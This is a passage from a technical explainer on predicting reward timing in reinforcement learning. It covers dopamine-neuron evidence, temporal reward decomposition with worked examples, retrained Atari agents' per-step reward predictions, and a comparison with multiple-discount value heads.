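An experiment could test the comparison directly by pairing cues that have the same value for the average neuron. Suppose one odour signals 1 unit of water in 0.6 seconds and another signals 1.69 units in 1.5 seconds. If responses are proportional to discounted value, they should be as follows:

| Discount factor per second | 1 unit in 0.6 s | 1.69 units in 1.5 s |
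|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.14 |

The neurons in the first row would respond more to the early water, and those in the last row would respond more to the larger amount. A decoder would need to recover both delays (0.6 and 1.5 seconds) and both amounts from these patterns, without knowing in advance that the amounts differ.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa et al., 2025) comes closer to this by proposing time–magnitude learning, which aims to learn the joint distribution of a reward's size and time instead of one discounted average. Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how steeply they discount delay and in how they respond to reward size. From 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue, the researchers could compute a two-dimensional map of the likely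 sizes and times of the reward. The predicted times also correlated with the animals' anticipatory behaviour, which is some evidence that the mice use similar information.

Heads that respond differently to reward size provide information that more discount factors can't. For example, the earlier head that counted rewards couldn't distinguish a certain 10 from an even chance of 5 or 15. At γ = 0.9 and delay 5, a head that counts only rewards above 12 would output 0 for the certain 10 and 0.295 for the gamble. Training heads with several thresholds, each at more than one discount factor, would show how likely rewards in each size range are and when they are due. This is a simplified, artificial version of the idea, and it would still miss links between rewards at different steps.

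### Predicting each reward separately

A designer can also train the critic to predict the timing of rewards directly. Towers and colleagues call their version temporal reward decomposition. The network has one output for the reward at each of the next N steps and a final output for all later rewards. Each output already includes the discount, and the agent picks the action whose outputs have the highest sum.

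A reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next action, so the algorithm makes the training targets by taking the outputs for the next state, multiplying them by γ and shifting them along by one place. The reward that the agent has just received is the target for the first output. There is no further place for the last output to shift into, so the algorithm adds the last two discounted outputs together to make the target for the final output.

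Suppose N is 3, γ is 0.9 and a reward of 10 is three steps away. The correct outputs are 0 for each of the next three rewards (delays 0, 1 and 2) and 7.29 for everything later. In the next state the reward has a delay of 2, so the correct outputs are 0, 0, 8.10 and 0. Shifting these gives targets of 0 for the three separate steps, and the final target is 0.9 × (8.10 + 0), or 7.29. In the state after that, the correct outputs are 0, 9, 0 and 0. Multiplying the 9 by 0.9 and moving it one place later gives the 8.10 in the state before.

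Every output uses the same next action, the one with the highest total, so all the outputs assume the same policy. Dividing an output by its discount weight then gives the average reward at that step. These agents use γ = 0.99, so the division multiplies the error in the fortieth output by only 1.5. At γ = 0.9 it would multiply the error by about 61, and small errors in the later outputs could look like large rewards.

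Each output can predict the discounted total for several steps, which covers a longer period without adding outputs. Six outputs of five steps each cover the same 30 steps as 30 single-step outputs. Within a group, reward size and delay again become ambiguous, but only on a small scale. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the first step of a group of five produces the same output as a reward of about 1.04 on the last step.

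### Retraining the Atari agents

Towers and colleagues used published agents that could already play the games, each as the teacher for a new agent with the extra outputs. The new agent first trained for a million steps on the teacher's stored experience and then for four million steps in the game, with a penalty for choosing actions differently from the teacher. The table gives the final scores for one training run per game, using agents that predict 25 steps separately.

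| Game | Teacher | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324.0 | 1,444.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433.0 | 2,756.0 |

The new agents scored from 3 to 13 per cent more than their teachers, but they also had extra training, so the decomposition may not be the cause of the improvement. In a wider comparison with three runs for each setting, neither the number of outputs nor the size of the groups lowered the final score much. The new agents trained at 248 steps per second, about 10 per cent slower than the ordinary agent's 274, partly because the teacher runs alongside them.

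The new agents' Q-values also moved close to the teachers'. This is a useful check on the total but not on the separate outputs. The outputs also describe the new agent, which may have learned to expect rewards at times the teacher never represented.

### What the agents predicted

To examine predictions in detail, Towers and colleagues trained agents to predict the reward at each of the next 40 steps separately. In one position from Space Invaders, the predictions peaked every eight or nine steps. The first two peaks were sharp, at 6 and 15 steps ahead. The third was split between steps 23 and 24, and the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. This fits the game, because the agent can shoot an alien only at intervals, and small differences in timing add up.

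In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent eats pellets as it moves, the peaks occurred roughly every three steps and stayed sharp until step 25. In Seaquest, the agent predicted a reward around step 5 but had low confidence in the exact step. A comparison of two actions in River Raid showed that moving left raised the expected reward in the near future from 0.2 to 0.8, and that the predictions for the two actions converged later.

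A reader can treat these predictions as probabilities if every reward has the same known size. Atari scores are whole numbers and the agents clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so each reward is −1, 0 or 1. In a game without penalties, a prediction of 0.8 therefore means an 80 per cent chance of scoring on that step. In a game with penalties, a prediction of 0.6 could mean an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 1.

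Clipping gives a kill worth 5 points and one worth 30 the same reward of 1, so the outputs show when the agent expects to score but not how much. The method can predict unclipped rewards in principle, as the drone's Q-values show, but the Atari results test only the timing. Low, flat predictions can also represent a reward that is certain to arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive on any of ten steps, it appears as ten predictions of 0.1, and a reader who looks only for tall peaks would overlook it.

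The main support for the Atari timelines is that they agree with what people know about the games. Towers and colleagues compare scores and total Q-values with those of the teachers, but they don't measure how often a reward arrived on the predicted step, which would be easy to do from recorded games. Ruggeri and colleagues made a stricter comparison, against exact probabilities, but their taxi simulation is far simpler than an Atari game.

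Separate predictions also let researchers study which parts of the screen matter for early and late rewards. Towers and colleagues used GradCAM, which estimates how strongly each region of an image influences a chosen output. In one Breakout position, the ball had the most influence on the prediction for the next step, and the bricks had more influence on the prediction for 40 steps ahead. This makes sense because the ball's position decides the next hit and the remaining bricks limit later scoring. In another position, at the end of an episode, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

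### Forty outputs or a few value heads

A few value heads would lose much of the detail in the Space Invaders pattern. As a worked example, suppose rewards of 1 arrive at delays 6 and 15, a third arrives at either 23 or 24 with equal chances, a fourth is equally likely on any step from 30 to 40, and no rewards follow. The values are 0.85 at γ = 0.9 and 3.29 at γ = 0.99. From these, the two-value formula gives a single reward of 3.80 at delay 14.2, which is close to the true total of 4 but loses the regular spacing of the rewards.

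A third head at γ = 0.8 would show that some reward is due earlier. Its correct output is 0.30, about twice the 0.16 that a single reward of 3.80 at delay 14.2 would produce. But the head wouldn't show that there are four rewards.

The formula does much worse if the agent keeps scoring every nine steps from step 44 onwards. The values become 0.86 and 10.73, and the formula gives a reward of 14.0 at a delay of 26.4 steps. About 69 per cent of the value at γ = 0.99 comes from beyond the first 40 steps. The decomposed critic puts that part into its final output, which again doesn't show how large or how far away the rewards are. Each added output would extend the timeline by one step, whereas a value head at γ = 0.999 would respond to rewards hundreds of steps ahead.

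Separate outputs are better for seeing that the agent expects to score at steps 6 and 15, or that waiting delays a reward by one step. A few value heads take less computation to fit and can cover distant rewards, but they are useful mainly when the reader already has a short list of possible futures. Towers and colleagues report only a 10 per cent slowdown for their method, so computing time may matter less than the need to retrain the agent, which also applies to value heads that train with the agent.

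The methods can also be combined. Using one or two extra discount factors for the final output would show roughly how far beyond step 40 its rewards lie. Towers and colleagues suggest other extensions, such as splitting each step's reward by source, or predicting its whole distribution to reveal gambles that can't be seen in the average.
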